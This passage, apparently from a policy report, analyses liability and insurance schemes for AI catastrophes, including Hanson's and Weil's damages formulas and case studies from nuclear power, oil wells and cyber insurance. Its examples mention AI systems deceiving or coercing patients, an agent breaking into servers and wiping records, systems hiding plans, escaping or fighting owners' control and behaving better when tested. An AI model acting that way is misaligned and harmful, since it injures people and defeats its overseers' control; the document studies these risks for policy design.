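Trout was surprised to conclude that limited assets are not the main problem with AI companies' incentives. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. The race for customers probably matters more, and a startup that is spending its money quickly may fear falling behind rivals more than it fears a rare disaster. Trout also notes that the simple theory includes only the money a company has now, although bankruptcy would cost its owners future profits as well.

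The 2026 figures support Trout's conclusion for a $30 billion accident, but not for one as costly as the pandemic. A company with $131.7 billion could pay less than 1 percent of the pandemic's $16 trillion cost, so it would spend a dollar on care only if that prevented about $120 of harm. Its owners could also lose the value of their shares, but Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.4 trillion in early December, according to Dina, which is less than a tenth of the harm.

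### Hanson's formula for near misses

A court can't collect much from a company that has caused a catastrophe, but it may be able to collect after a near miss, meaning a harm that the company can pay for and that came about in the way a catastrophe might. If the damages for near misses were high enough, companies would try to prevent them, and that might also prevent catastrophes.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a scheme of this kind in *Foom Liability*, published on Overcoming Bias. It addresses a disaster in which an AI system rapidly improves itself, its goals change without its owners noticing anything worrying, and it ends up killing everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than some people, and wanted a policy that would cost little if the danger was small and help a great deal if it was large. He expects many near misses for every such disaster, because so many things have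 to go wrong for one to happen. For example, the system might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape its owners' control without being able to do much damage.

Hanson would make companies strictly liable, because it is hard to judge how much care such a system requires. He would calculate the damages as follows:

D = (M + H) × F^N

D is the amount the company owes, and H is the harm to the victims. Lawmakers would choose M, a fixed sum above zero, and F, a multiplier greater than one. N is the number of the following conditions that contributed to the harm:

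- The system was improving itself.
- It was acting as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owner monitored it negligently.
- Its values changed greatly.
- It fought its owner for control of itself.
- It stole property from someone other than its owner.

Suppose M is $10 million, F is 3, and the victims suffer $5 million of harm.

| Conditions that contributed (N) | Multiplier (F^N) | Damages |
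|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | $15 million |
| 1 | 3 | $45 million |
| 2 | 9 | $135 million |
| 4 | 81 | $1.215 billion |
| 8 | 6,561 | $98.4 billion |

Since each condition triples the damages, a developer has a reason to leave out a dangerous feature even if it can't tell exactly how dangerous the feature is. But the amount it owes then depends heavily on how many conditions a court decides were met. The debt-collection agent did $30 million of damage when it wiped the freight company's records. It clearly met the condition of acting as an agent, but a court might or might not decide that it could do a wide range of tasks, or that breaking into a server amounts to stealing property. With the same M and F, the developer would owe $120 million for one condition, $360 million for two and $1.08 billion for three.

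A near miss that met all eight conditions could bankrupt most developers, so Hanson would also require companies to carry insurance. He later suggested paying part of the damages to a much wider group than the victims, because someone who could collect $1.2 billion for a $5 million injury would have little reason to avoid being injured. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people arguing that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, replied that he could see the scheme helping if governments enforced it worldwide.

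### Weil's formula

Hanson's damages grow with the number of warning signs. The law professor Gabriel Weil would instead base them on an estimate of the risk that the company took. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It has trouble recruiting patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them become ill. They can sue for their injuries. But the company couldn't have been sure that its system would go wrong in such a limited way, and Weil wants it to pay for the worse outcomes it risked as well. It would do so through punitive damages, calculated separately for each plaintiff:

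S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | The punitive damages in this plaintiff's case |
| N | The expected harm for which no court could make the company pay, estimated as of the time the company trained or released the system |
| CP | This plaintiff's compensatory damages |
| CT | The total expected harm for which courts could make the company pay |
| EP | How much the catastrophic risk falls when the company prevents injuries like this plaintiff's. If halving those injuries also halves the risk, EP is 1. If it reduces the risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2. |
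| EA | The average of that measure across all the injuries for which courts could make the company pay |

Weil's N is an amount of money, whereas Hanson's N is a count of conditions.

Suppose that releasing the clinical-trial system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. If each of eight billion lives is worth $10 million, roughly the figure that US regulators use, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, even without counting future generations. The expected harm is one millionth of that, or $80 billion. Suppose the system also does $2 billion of harm to patients, of which one patient's share is $10 million. If this patient's injury is typical, so that EP equals EA, the punitive damages are $80 billion × 1/200, or $400 million. If preventing injuries like this one would reduce the extinction risk only a fifth as much as preventing an average injury, the punitive damages are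 $80 million. Punitive damages in other cases would then be higher, because the total across all plaintiffs is still $80 billion.

The formula rewards companies for reducing the catastrophic risk. A developer that halved the harm to patients would save $1 billion in compensation but would still owe $80 billion in punitive damages. If it halved the extinction risk instead, it would save $40 billion.

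However, few AI companies could pay $80 billion, and a risk of one in 10,000 would produce punitive damages of $8 trillion. The formula therefore becomes harder to enforce as the risk grows. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Weil acknowledged that the award would be too big to collect if the chance of catastrophe was around 50 percent. In this example, however, it would become too big to collect at a tiny fraction of that risk.

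Courts would also need to decide which harms to include in N. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies usually cover at most about $10 billion. He would start with a low threshold and raise it if a company proved that it could insure against larger harms. If it could buy $100 billion of cover, for example, ordinary damages would compensate for harms up to $100 billion, and N would include only larger ones.

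### How evaluations would supply the numbers

Juries already estimate compensatory damages. Weil suggests estimating N with evaluations, which test what an AI system can do and how it tends to behave. Evaluators would list the ways the system might cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the system is capable of it and the chance that a capable system would do it. If those chances were 1 percent and one in 10,000, that route to catastrophe would add one in a million to the risk.

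The evaluators could multiply the probability of each harm by its size and add up the results. The total would be a minimum figure for N, because they would probably miss some possibilities. They could also look for general warning signs, such as a tendency to deceive people or resist being shut down.

The jury would have to judge the risk using what the developer knew, or should have known, when it trained or released the system, so in principle the developer could not reduce its damages by refusing to run the evaluations. Weil thinks a near miss can help evaluators decide which ways a catastrophe could have happened to examine, but should not change their estimates of how likely each one was. On AXRP, he gave near misses somewhat more weight, because the way a system fails can reveal what the company should have known.

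Such small probabilities are very hard to measure. If a system behaves well in 30,000 test runs, evaluators can be 95 percent confident only that it misbehaves less than about once in 10,000 runs. This assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system doesn't behave better because it has detected the test. EP and EA may be even harder to estimate, because they depend on how preventing an actual injury would have affected a catastrophe that never happened. Weil says the formula needs more work before courts could apply it reliably.

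Hanson designed his formula partly to limit the discretion of judges and juries, and it doesn't require an estimate of the chance of extinction. Weil objects that its weights are arbitrary and that conditions such as self-improvement don't have clear yes-or-no answers. He would accept a simpler formula written into law if it tracked the real risk well enough, but he does not think anyone has found one.

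### When there is no near miss

Both schemes depend on smaller failures happening before a catastrophe. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, worried that an AI system might be either harmless or capable enough to do terrible things without being caught. Weil replied that a dangerous system might still reveal itself, perhaps because it had no goal beyond its current task or because it tried to take control too early. A few near misses could be enough for the schemes to work, and in theory none would have to occur if companies expected them and took care to avoid them. But Weil conceded that if some kinds of catastrophe come without near misses, preventing them will require other policies.

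The same problem arises when near misses are possible but unlikely. Suppose the clinical-trial system had only a 10 percent chance of doing its $2 billion of harm to patients, and otherwise nobody would have a claim. If courts award $80 billion in punitive damages whenever patients are harmed, the developer expects to pay only $8 billion for an $80 billion risk.

Weil's definition of CT could correct for this. The expected harm to patients is $200 million, and using that figure in the formula multiplies total punitive damages by ten, to $800 billion, which the developer couldn't pay. Weil also suggests estimating CT from the harm the system actually did, which would bring the total back down to $80 billion and leave the developer paying too little on average.

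The break-in at Hugging Face looks like a near miss, and it shows that capable systems can fail in ways that people notice. But Hugging Face decided not to sue, and without a lawsuit OpenAI would have paid nothing under either formula.

Hugging Face might have sued OpenAI if it could have won a larger award. With the values of M and F used above, OpenAI would owe $297 million if Hugging Face's loss was $1 million and a court found that three of Hanson's conditions had contributed to it. That is almost three times the value of the computing that Hugging Face requested instead.

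### Removing the warnings but not the danger

A company might also prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, it could train its clinical-trial system never to deceive patients, while the system remained willing to deceive people when it had more to gain. Under Weil's formula, the developer still owes the full $80 billion in punitive damages if it removes only some of the harm to patients. But if it removes all the harm, nobody can sue, and the developer avoids the $80 billion even if the extinction risk hasn't changed.

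Weil told AXRP that he worries about this. Under his formula, awards are largest for injuries whose prevention would also reduce the catastrophic risk, which gives companies more reason to fix the underlying problem. But that only works as long as at least one victim has a claim.

Hanson's list has a similar weakness. A developer could reduce its damages by building a system that was less agentic or could do fewer tasks, which might make a catastrophe less likely. But it could also pay less if its system deceived people so well that nobody could prove the deception.

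### Juries and the limits on punitive damages

A jury using Weil's formula would have to choose between experts who disagree widely. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event at 5 percent, and a tenth put it at 25 percent or more. But the jury would need the probability that a single system causes such an event, which might be thousands of times smaller and even more disputed.

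Weil replies that juries already listen to rival experts and put a price on pain and suffering. He argues that their errors would do little harm if their estimates were as likely to be too high as too low. He also points out that a regulator would need to know both how large the risk was and what to do about it.

Errors in jury awards stop canceling out when a company can't pay the higher awards. Suppose a developer with $80 billion takes an $80 billion risk, and juries are equally likely to award $40 billion or $120 billion. The average award is correct, but the developer can't pay more than $80 billion, so it pays $60 billion on average.

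Current law would block most of these awards. American courts generally require malice or recklessness before they allow punitive damages, and the US Constitution limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court wrote that few punitive awards of ten or more times compensation would be acceptable. In the clinical-trial example, the typical patient's punitive damages would be 40 times compensation. The punitive part of Hanson's $1.215 billion award would be 242 times the $5 million of harm. If punitive damages were limited to nine times compensation, they would total at most $18 billion for the clinical trial instead of $80 billion.

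Weil doesn't expect courts to change these rules on their own. Polinsky and Shavell argued long ago that punitive damages should make up for the cases where wrongdoers escape liability, but courts did not adopt their approach. State legislatures could remove the recklessness requirement. Weil thinks a statute might also ease the constitutional problem, because companies would have advance warning that they could owe these damages. Legislatures could also send some of the money to an AI safety fund, an option Weil (2024) discusses in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.

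### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman's shared residual liability deals with limited assets more directly, by making rivals pay what one AI company can't. States already have a similar arrangement for insurance companies, in which the surviving insurers help pay the claims of one that fails.

Suppose the developer with $10 billion has three rivals, which would pay 50, 30 and 20 percent of the remaining $20 billion. The chance of an accident is 1 percent, and the test would cut that chance by 80 percent.

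| Company | What it pays after an accident | What the test saves it on average |
|---|---:|---:|
| The developer | $10 billion | $80 million |
| Rival A | $10 billion | $80 million |
| Rival B | $6 billion | $48 million |
| Rival C | $4 billion | $32 million |
| Total | $30 billion | $240 million |

The four companies together would save $240 million by running the $205 million test. But the developer would lose $125 million by running it alone, and no single rival would save enough to cover that loss. The rivals would have to share the cost, and each would prefer the others to pay.

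Friedman expects companies to overcome this problem by making safety agreements, which could include outside audits. AI companies understand one another's technology better than most regulators do, so they might be good at spotting carelessness.

The companies also compete with one another, so they can't be relied on to police each other. In the earlier example, a developer that delays its release loses an extra $30 million a week to its rivals. Those rivals would profit from demanding a long test even if it was useless, so the developer would have good reason to distrust their warnings. It might also refuse to show them its systems, to protect its trade secrets. Independent auditors could reduce both problems if the companies trusted them.

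Friedman suggests dividing the bill according to each company's risk, measured with a formula that includes computing power, model size and AI revenue. Those figures are easy to check, but they mostly measure how large a company is. Unless the formula also included safety practices, a developer that tested its systems thoroughly would owe the same share as an equally large one that didn't.

Shared liability could make a developer less careful if it expected rivals to pay for the harm it caused. Friedman's simplest solution is to make the rivals pay only after the developer has used up all its assets. But he worries that this could bankrupt a company on the verge of an important safety discovery, or hand its staff and technology to a less scrupulous owner. The rivals could instead start paying once damages exceed a fixed amount, and the developer could repay them over time. Friedman adds that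 if companies expected their rivals to become more reckless, they would have more reason to monitor them.

Friedman acknowledges that the scheme would do little if courts rarely found AI companies liable. It would also be limited by what the whole industry could pay. A large enough catastrophe could bankrupt careful companies along with the careless one, and foreign developers that had paid nothing could then take their customers.

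## Whether insurance makes a company more careful or less

Insurance can cover damages larger than a developer's assets, but a developer has less reason to prevent an accident when someone else will pay for it. Economists call this loss of caution moral hazard, and legal scholars disagree about how often insurers overcome it.

The four-week test costs $205 million and reduces expected damages by $240 million, so a strictly liable developer that can pay for all the harm would run it. Suppose this developer buys $30 billion of cover for a fixed premium of $300 million, which equals its expected liability. No insurer sells that much cover, but the figure keeps the arithmetic simple. The $240 million reduction would now benefit only the insurer, while the developer would still pay for the test, so the developer skips it.

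### What insurers can do about moral hazard

An insurer can use a deductible to leave part of the loss with its customer. With a $5 billion deductible, the test would save the developer $40 million, still much less than the test costs. The deductible would have to be about $25.6 billion to justify the test, and the insurance would then cover less than a sixth of the loss from the accident.

Premiums encourage testing better when the insurer knows enough to charge less for a tested system. If it charges $300 million without the test and $60 million with it, the developer saves $240 million by testing, the same as before it bought insurance. The insurer can also refuse to cover an untested system, or make the test a condition of the policy and reject the claim if the developer skipped it. Rejecting the claim saves the insurer money, but the victims may then get nothing if the developer can't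 pay.

To use these tools, the insurer has to find out how careful its customer is. Some car insurers monitor how their customers drive, and nuclear insurers inspect power plants. Trout adds that insurers sometimes advise customers on safety, pay for safety research and lobby governments for stricter rules. Car insurers, for example, lobbied to make airbags compulsory.

Insurers have reasons to reduce the risks that people pay them to cover. Once an insurer has sold a policy, it saves money on every claim it prevents. Lower risks also let it charge less and win customers from its rivals, and large companies often buy insurance partly for the safety advice.

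A liability insurer can also save money by helping its customers escape liability for harm they cause. Hiring lawyers to keep a damaging report out of court may be cheaper than preventing the next accident. Trout considers this the worst way for insurance to fail, and cites research that found that insurers covering employers against employees' lawsuits mostly coached them on how to avoid lawsuits.

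### When insurance can reduce harm

Trout's proposed test for whether insurance makes an industry safer is whether insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard adds. They can do so only if something had already distorted the company's incentives, because an insurer can't improve on a company that was taking the right amount of care. The table illustrates this with the testing example, comparing a developer that could pay the full $30 billion with one that has only $10 billion.

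| Developer's assets | Insurance | What the test saves the developer | Does it run the $205 million test? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Enough to pay for everything | None | $240 million | Yes |
| Enough to pay for everything | Full cover, fixed premium | Nothing | No |
| Enough to pay for everything | Full cover, cheaper after testing | $240 million | Yes |
| $10 billion | None | $80 million | No |
| $10 billion | Full cover, fixed premium | Nothing | No |
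| $10 billion | Full cover, cheaper after testing | $240 million | Yes |

For the richer developer, an insurer can at most restore the incentive that the insurance took away. Accurate pricing triples the value of the test for the developer with $10 billion, but a fixed premium makes that developer even less careful than before, because it no longer has a reason to take cheaper precautions either.

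The developer with $10 billion wouldn't buy full cover by choice, because the insurance costs $300 million and the developer's own expected liability is only $100 million. A law would have to require it. Trout cites strong evidence from environmental accidents that companies take too little care when they can't pay for the damage, and that compulsory insurance can help.

Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is a startup that helps insurers price AI risks and could gain if governments made AI companies buy insurance. According to a disclosure in Trout (2026), *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout did the research before joining the company, and the company didn't pay for it.

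Trout lists other distortions besides limited assets and overconfidence. A developer pays for its own safety research while its rivals copy the results. One company's disaster could turn the public against all AI developers, as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant hurt the whole nuclear industry. An insurer that covers several developers benefits from safety research no matter which of them uses it, and has no stake in which one wins the most customers.

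Trout accepts that accurate premiums wouldn't end that race. When a delay sends customers to a rival, the four-week test costs the developer $325 million, so a $240 million discount isn't enough to make it run the test. The insurer would have to refuse to cover anyone who skipped the test. If the law also required insurance, no developer could get ahead by releasing early.

Lawmakers could instead require the developer to hold enough money to pay for an accident. That would also raise the value of the test to $240 million, without relying on an insurer to judge the risk. But it would do little about managers who don't believe the accident will happen.

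### Nuclear power

In the early years of nuclear power, American electricity companies largely refused to build plants without affordable insurance, which nobody would sell them. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the companies' liability for accidents and required them to carry insurance.

The owner of each plant site now buys $500 million of liability cover from a single pool of insurers, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes this second layer as a form of self-insurance by the industry, and calls the payments "retrospective premiums" because the owners pay them only after an accident.

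After a $5 billion accident, the insurers would pay $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors in the scheme would pay about $47 million per reactor. A $30 billion accident would exhaust the scheme. The insurance, the retrospective premiums and a 5 percent surcharge would provide about $16.3 billion, and Congress would have to decide what to do about the other $13.7 billion.

Safe and dangerous plants pay the same retrospective premiums, so these payments don't reward an owner for its own care. But they give each owner a reason to worry about safety at the other plants, and Friedman's shared liability would do the same among AI companies.

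Trout reports that the insurance pool, American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and charges more for those that score badly. Its scores correlate with the regulator's reports and with a safety index that the industry mostly keeps private.

Nuclear insurers also seem to have judged the overall risk well, even though they had few accidents to learn from. A premium implies an estimate of how often accidents happen. In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million, enough to pay a full $500 million claim once every 455 years if the insurer had no other costs. Trout reports that a 1981 study used similar reasoning and found that premiums then implied one serious accident in about 400 years of running a reactor. The latest government report at the time had estimated one in 20,000 years. In 1992, a review of actual incidents found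 the insurers' figure more accurate.

It is harder to say how much safer the insurers made the plants. Trout gives them substantial credit for a fall of more than 90 percent in critical safety incidents, but government inspectors were watching the same plants, and the country has no uninsured ones for comparison. Premiums are tiny next to the value of the electricity a plant sells, so even doubling them would give an owner little reason to spend more on safety. If the insurers made a difference, it was probably because they inspected the plants and because an owner can't run a plant without insurance.

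### Oil and gas wells in Texas

The evidence from Texas is better, because an economist could compare drilling companies before and after they needed financial backing. The owner of an oil or gas well is supposed to seal it at the end of its life, so that it doesn't pollute groundwater or leak methane. Sealing a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). A company with few assets can go bankrupt instead and leave an orphan well for the state to deal with.

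In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every driller to post a bond, which is a third party's guarantee to pay costs the driller is liable for but doesn't pay. The insurers who sold these bonds based their prices on each driller's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

The requirement took effect for each company when it next renewed its annual license after February 2002. The state had assigned the renewal months, so for a year some drillers had bonds while similar ones did not yet need them. Boomhower used this staggered start and the state's records to study what changed (*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, 2019). The figures below come from the paper's online appendix.

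| Outcome | Change around the time of the law |
|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of companies leaving the industry each year | From 16.5% to 28.3% |
| Largest fifth of companies leaving the industry each year | From 7.0% to 7.1% |
| Oil and gas output of the smallest four-fifths of companies | Down 5% |
| Orphan wells left by departing companies | From about 16 a month to about 3 |
| Violations of water-protection rules, per lease | Down about 25% |
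| Blowouts (uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas), per active drilling rig | Down 69% |

The law mainly affected the companies that had been least able to pay for damage, as the theory of limited assets predicts. Violations by large drillers barely changed. Some of the improvement came from better practices, but many small drillers also cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the industry. Most of the production moved to larger companies with better records.

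The figure for blowouts is less certain than the others. Boomhower couldn't reliably match blowouts to individual companies, so he used totals for the whole state. Blowouts fell 51 percent compared with Louisiana, which had no such law. Boomhower also measured the fall from June 2001, when the law passed, nine months before any company had to comply. Drillers may have prepared early, but something else could have contributed. Boomhower checked the other rules that Texas changed in those two years and found that most were procedural.

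Companies can still get around the requirement. A large company can sell an old well to a small one that will never be able to seal it. NBER describes a study, co-written by Boomhower, of several hundred thousand wells in four states between 1992 and 2023. Five years after a sale, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been sealed than wells that had stayed with the same company. Texas now has more than 11,000 orphan wells, a record, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026).

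An AI developer could try something similar by licensing a risky system to a small company with few assets, although victims might still be able to sue the developer. Another reason for caution in applying the Texas results to AI is that a bond creates less moral hazard than ordinary liability insurance, because the guarantor can usually demand the money back from the company after paying.

### Cars

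Car insurers have made driving safer in some ways and more dangerous in others. Their biggest success may be in research. They set up an institute that crash-tested cars long before the government's highway safety agency did. Millions of drivers couldn't easily organize tests themselves, and carmakers had an obvious reason to overrate their own cars. Insurers would save money on claims if people bought safer cars, so buyers could trust their ratings more.

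Trout says this work contributed to a 90 percent fall in deaths per mile driven over the twentieth century. Better roads, better medicine and seat-belt laws also contributed, so the insurers' share is unclear.

Monitoring seems to help too. Trout cites an American study of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount. Careful drivers were more likely to volunteer, but the volunteers also became 30 percent safer once the monitoring began. The study doesn't show how reckless drivers would respond, since they are the most likely to refuse.

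Requiring people to buy insurance may, on its own, do harm. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied American states in the decades when many of them made car insurance compulsory, and found that traffic deaths rose as more drivers became insured. An insurer usually can't see whether a driver is speeding, so a newly insured driver may pay less for a crash without paying much more in premiums for driving badly. An AI developer with a fixed premium is in the same position.

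Other studies of car insurance point to a smaller effect. Some states changed their laws so that each driver's own insurer pays for injuries, whoever caused the crash. According to Trout, the many studies comparing these states with others found no conclusive evidence that accidents became more common.

### Cybersecurity, and a dispute about AI

Of the four kinds of insurance, insurance against cyberattacks is the most similar to AI insurance and has the weakest record on safety. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that AI insurers will have the same problems as cyber insurers, or worse ones.

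Before selling a cyber policy, an insurer usually sends the company a long questionnaire about its security. The company may truthfully answer that it asks employees for proof of identity besides a password, but the answers often don't show whether this check is set up properly. A closer inspection would cost more and might drive the customer to a less demanding rival. So most insurers set premiums by the company's revenue and industry, and a company that improves its security often pays about as much as before.

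Cyber insurers also lacked data, because companies generally didn't have to report attacks unless the attacks exposed personal information. Attackers also kept changing their methods. Insurers were unprepared when ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Even insurers' own files don't always show which safeguards a company had when it was attacked, partly because lawyers discourage written findings.

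Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to find it even harder to make AI safer. Companies can keep many AI failures secret. Few insurers employ people who could audit an AI system, and experts don't agree on which safeguards work. Many businesses also depend on the same few AI models, so one flaw could produce claims from thousands of them at once. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for self-driving cars, whose crashes are hard to hide and may be common enough to study. For most other AI risks, they think insurers will help customers limit their liability without making the systems safer. They would rather have governments require companies to report incidents and safeguards.

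Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses instead of relying only on annual questionnaires, and they have agreed on some safeguards that every customer must have. AI systems may be easier to study than nuclear plants were, since an insurer can cheaply try to make one misbehave before it hurts anyone.

Trout also points out that cyber insurance makes money. In 2017 the NotPetya malware caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32 cents for each dollar of premiums that year. But these profits don't show that insurance makes companies more careful. An insurer can make a steady profit by charging every company of the same size the same amount, which gives none of them a reason to be careful.

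The two sides also explain the later losses differently. Trout blames the jump in 2020 and 2021 on the coronavirus pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers. If ransomware claims had already begun to surge in 2019, as Schwarcz and Wolff say, the pandemic can explain only part of the jump.

Trout's best argument is that premiums can discourage a developer from releasing a system widely even if the insurer can't tell how safe it is. If premiums rise with the number of users, the developer has to pay something for the danger of a wide release. This could matter in an industry that is releasing products too quickly.

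But crude premiums can't separate safe products from dangerous ones. Suppose two AI products would each earn $40 million, and that one would cause $60 million of expected harm and the other $10 million. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges each the average, $35 million, and both stay on the market. If there were two dangerous products for every safe one, the average would be about $43 million, and all three would be withdrawn.

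### Why insurers do better in some industries

Insurers watch a few large customers more closely than many small ones. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. American Nuclear Insurers has fewer than a hundred working reactors to monitor, while a cyber insurer may have thousands of small businesses that each pay too little to justify an inspection. The many businesses that use AI models are more like the cyber insurer's customers, but the leading developers are more like the nuclear plants.

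Whether insurance makes a company more careful also depends on the size of the possible loss. An insurer can learn about a new risk by selling small policies and adjusting its prices as claims come in. That approach is too risky for a disaster that might bankrupt it. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Trout finds that cover for small, frequent pollution has sometimes made companies less careful or had little effect, while cover for large oil spills and leaks from storage tanks seems to have made them more careful.

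The insurer must also be able to see how careful its customer is. Texas kept records of drillers' violations, and nuclear inspectors can walk through a plant. An AI insurer can test a model, but the developer may change it a month later. It is harder still to see whether engineers feel free to report a problem or whether managers listen to them.

Insurers also need reasonably stable law. If they can't predict what courts will award, they don't know which precautions will save them money. A long gap between the mistake and the claim makes this worse. Workers who breathed asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s sued decades later. By then, some of the companies responsible no longer existed, and the premiums could no longer influence anyone's behavior. American law on AI liability is unsettled, and a flaw that an AI system introduces today could also take years to cause harm.

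Clearer liability leaves less for lawyers to dispute. Trout gives the example of workplace injuries in the United States, where new laws in the 1910s made employers pay for injuries without proof of negligence. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Machines and labor law were also changing, so the decline can't all be attributed to insurers.

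Insurers invest more in safety when they keep the savings. If one insurer pays to develop a good test for AI agents and its customers become safer, a rival can offer those customers a lower price without having paid for the research. A nuclear insurer with no rivals doesn't have this problem. Trout cites evidence from Swiss housing insurance that monopoly insurers spend more on preventing losses.

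### Two designs for compulsory AI insurance

Trout doubts that AI companies will buy enough insurance against catastrophes, or that insurers will offer it, unless governments step in. Trout compares two laws that would require this insurance.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to buy insurance | Many developers and businesses that use AI | The few developers of the most advanced models |
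| Harms covered | A wide variety, including small and frequent ones | Specific catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers can exclude many risks | Insurers can't exclude the catastrophes named in the law |
| Who can provide the insurance | Any insurer, including one the developer owns | Financially strong insurers that the developer doesn't own |

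Trout expects that under the broad law, several insurers would compete for customers. They would keep prices low to gain business and collect data, do little research in advance, and exclude catastrophes if they could. Companies would have more insurance but little new reason to be careful. Under the narrow law, an insurer would have a few large customers and face a possible loss too big to ignore, so it would have to study the risk before the first accident.

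However, the insurance might not be available. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might sell several hundred million dollars of cover for such risks, at a yearly price of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 percent for typical cyber insurance. Trout expects that nobody would sell cover far above $500 million. Much like the permanent ban that McCluskey imagined, a law that required the insurance anyway could stop AI development altogether, which Trout doesn't want.

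Even if insurers did sell it, $2 billion of cover would offset little of the cost of the four-week test. If the developer with $10 billion had to buy the cover, the test would reduce expected damages by $80 million for the developer and $16 million for the insurer. A discount equal to the insurer's $16 million would bring the developer's total savings to $96 million, less than half the cost of the test. An insurer that charged 10 percent because it knew so little might offer a bigger discount. If the test persuaded it to charge 6 percent, the developer would save $80 million on the premium and $160 million in all, which is still less than the test costs. The insurer would therefore have to require the test as a condition of the policy.

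$2 billion is a small sum for the richest developers. Anthropic could pay such a claim out of its own cash, so the law would affect the company mainly by giving an outsider the power to inspect its systems and refuse to cover them. To make premiums a stronger incentive, lawmakers would have to require much more cover, which would be even harder to find.

### Captives and mutuals

The largest companies might try to satisfy such a law with a pure captive, an insurance company they own that insures only them. Google and Microsoft already have captives for other risks. A captive can save its parent money, but it is unlikely to refuse the parent cover or demand a test that the parent doesn't want to run. Trout would therefore not let pure captives satisfy the law. Allowing them would also put smaller developers at a disadvantage, who would have to find an outside insurer or go uninsured.

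Trout would prefer the AI companies to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own together. Each developer would pay according to its size and risk, and the mutual would return any surplus to its members. As under Friedman's scheme, each member would have a reason to want the others to be careful. AI companies could also lend the mutual engineers, who know far more about the technology than an ordinary insurer does. The nuclear industry has a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures plants for the cost of cleaning up after an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires at least $1.06 billion of this insurance per site.

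Trout reports that mutuals account for nearly all the best-known cases of insurers making an industry safer. Even scholars who doubt that insurance usually does this agree that specialized insurers can be good at preventing losses. If the AI companies failed to organize a mutual, Trout would have the government make existing insurers share the risk through a joint company. That company would probably charge more than a mutual and have a worse relationship with the developers.

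A mutual might also make it legally safer for rivals to discuss testing, because the federal McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts much of the insurance business from antitrust law. Members still could not use the mutual to boycott a rival, and courts have read the exemption narrowly, so it might not protect an agreement to delay releases.

With so few members, the mutual couldn't spread the risk very far. If five developers each paid $200 million a year, a $2 billion claim would use up two years of their combined premiums. Trout accepts that pooling works poorly for rare disasters, and hopes that fear of such a claim would push the insurer to prevent one.

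Negligence law could weaken a mutual insurer's motive to fund safety research, because courts judge care partly by industry custom. A mutual that insured every leading developer would benefit from making each of them meet the usual standard, because a company that fell short could lose in court. But if the mutual paid for research that led to a better test, courts might start to expect every developer to use it, and the mutual's members could owe more damages. Trout recognizes this danger and favors strict liability for catastrophes, under which the members would owe damages regardless of the industry's standard.

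## How insurers test AI systems before covering them

An insurer can reward a company for being careful only if it can tell how careful the company is. Some insurers of AI agents try to find out by having testers attack the agent before covering it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, publishes a standard called AIUC-1 that includes such tests, and some insurers offer AI cover to companies whose agents meet the standard.

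Suppose the debt-collection agent belongs to a startup that rents the underlying model from a larger AI company. The startup's customers want it to carry insurance, so it applies for AIUC-1 certification.

### One application, step by step

The startup first has to list what could go wrong, which might include threatening messages to debtors, leaked account records and demands sent to the wrong person. Testers are much more likely to look for a break-in at a freight company if it is on the list. The AIUC-1 standard requires the startup to sort possible harms into categories and grade their severity. A copy of the standard accompanies AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system.

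The insurer's underwriter then asks how the agent works and who supervises it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking whether the agent only recommends actions or carries them out, and whether the person in charge of AI risk can explain the main safeguards. One such safeguard is the "rule of two", which says an agent should have at most two of three abilities: reading material from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and communicating with outsiders or making important changes. A debt-collection agent that reads debtors' emails, opens their accounts and writes back to them has all three.

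Next come the tests. Trout and colleagues describe four kinds, which the table applies to the startup's agent.

| Test | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
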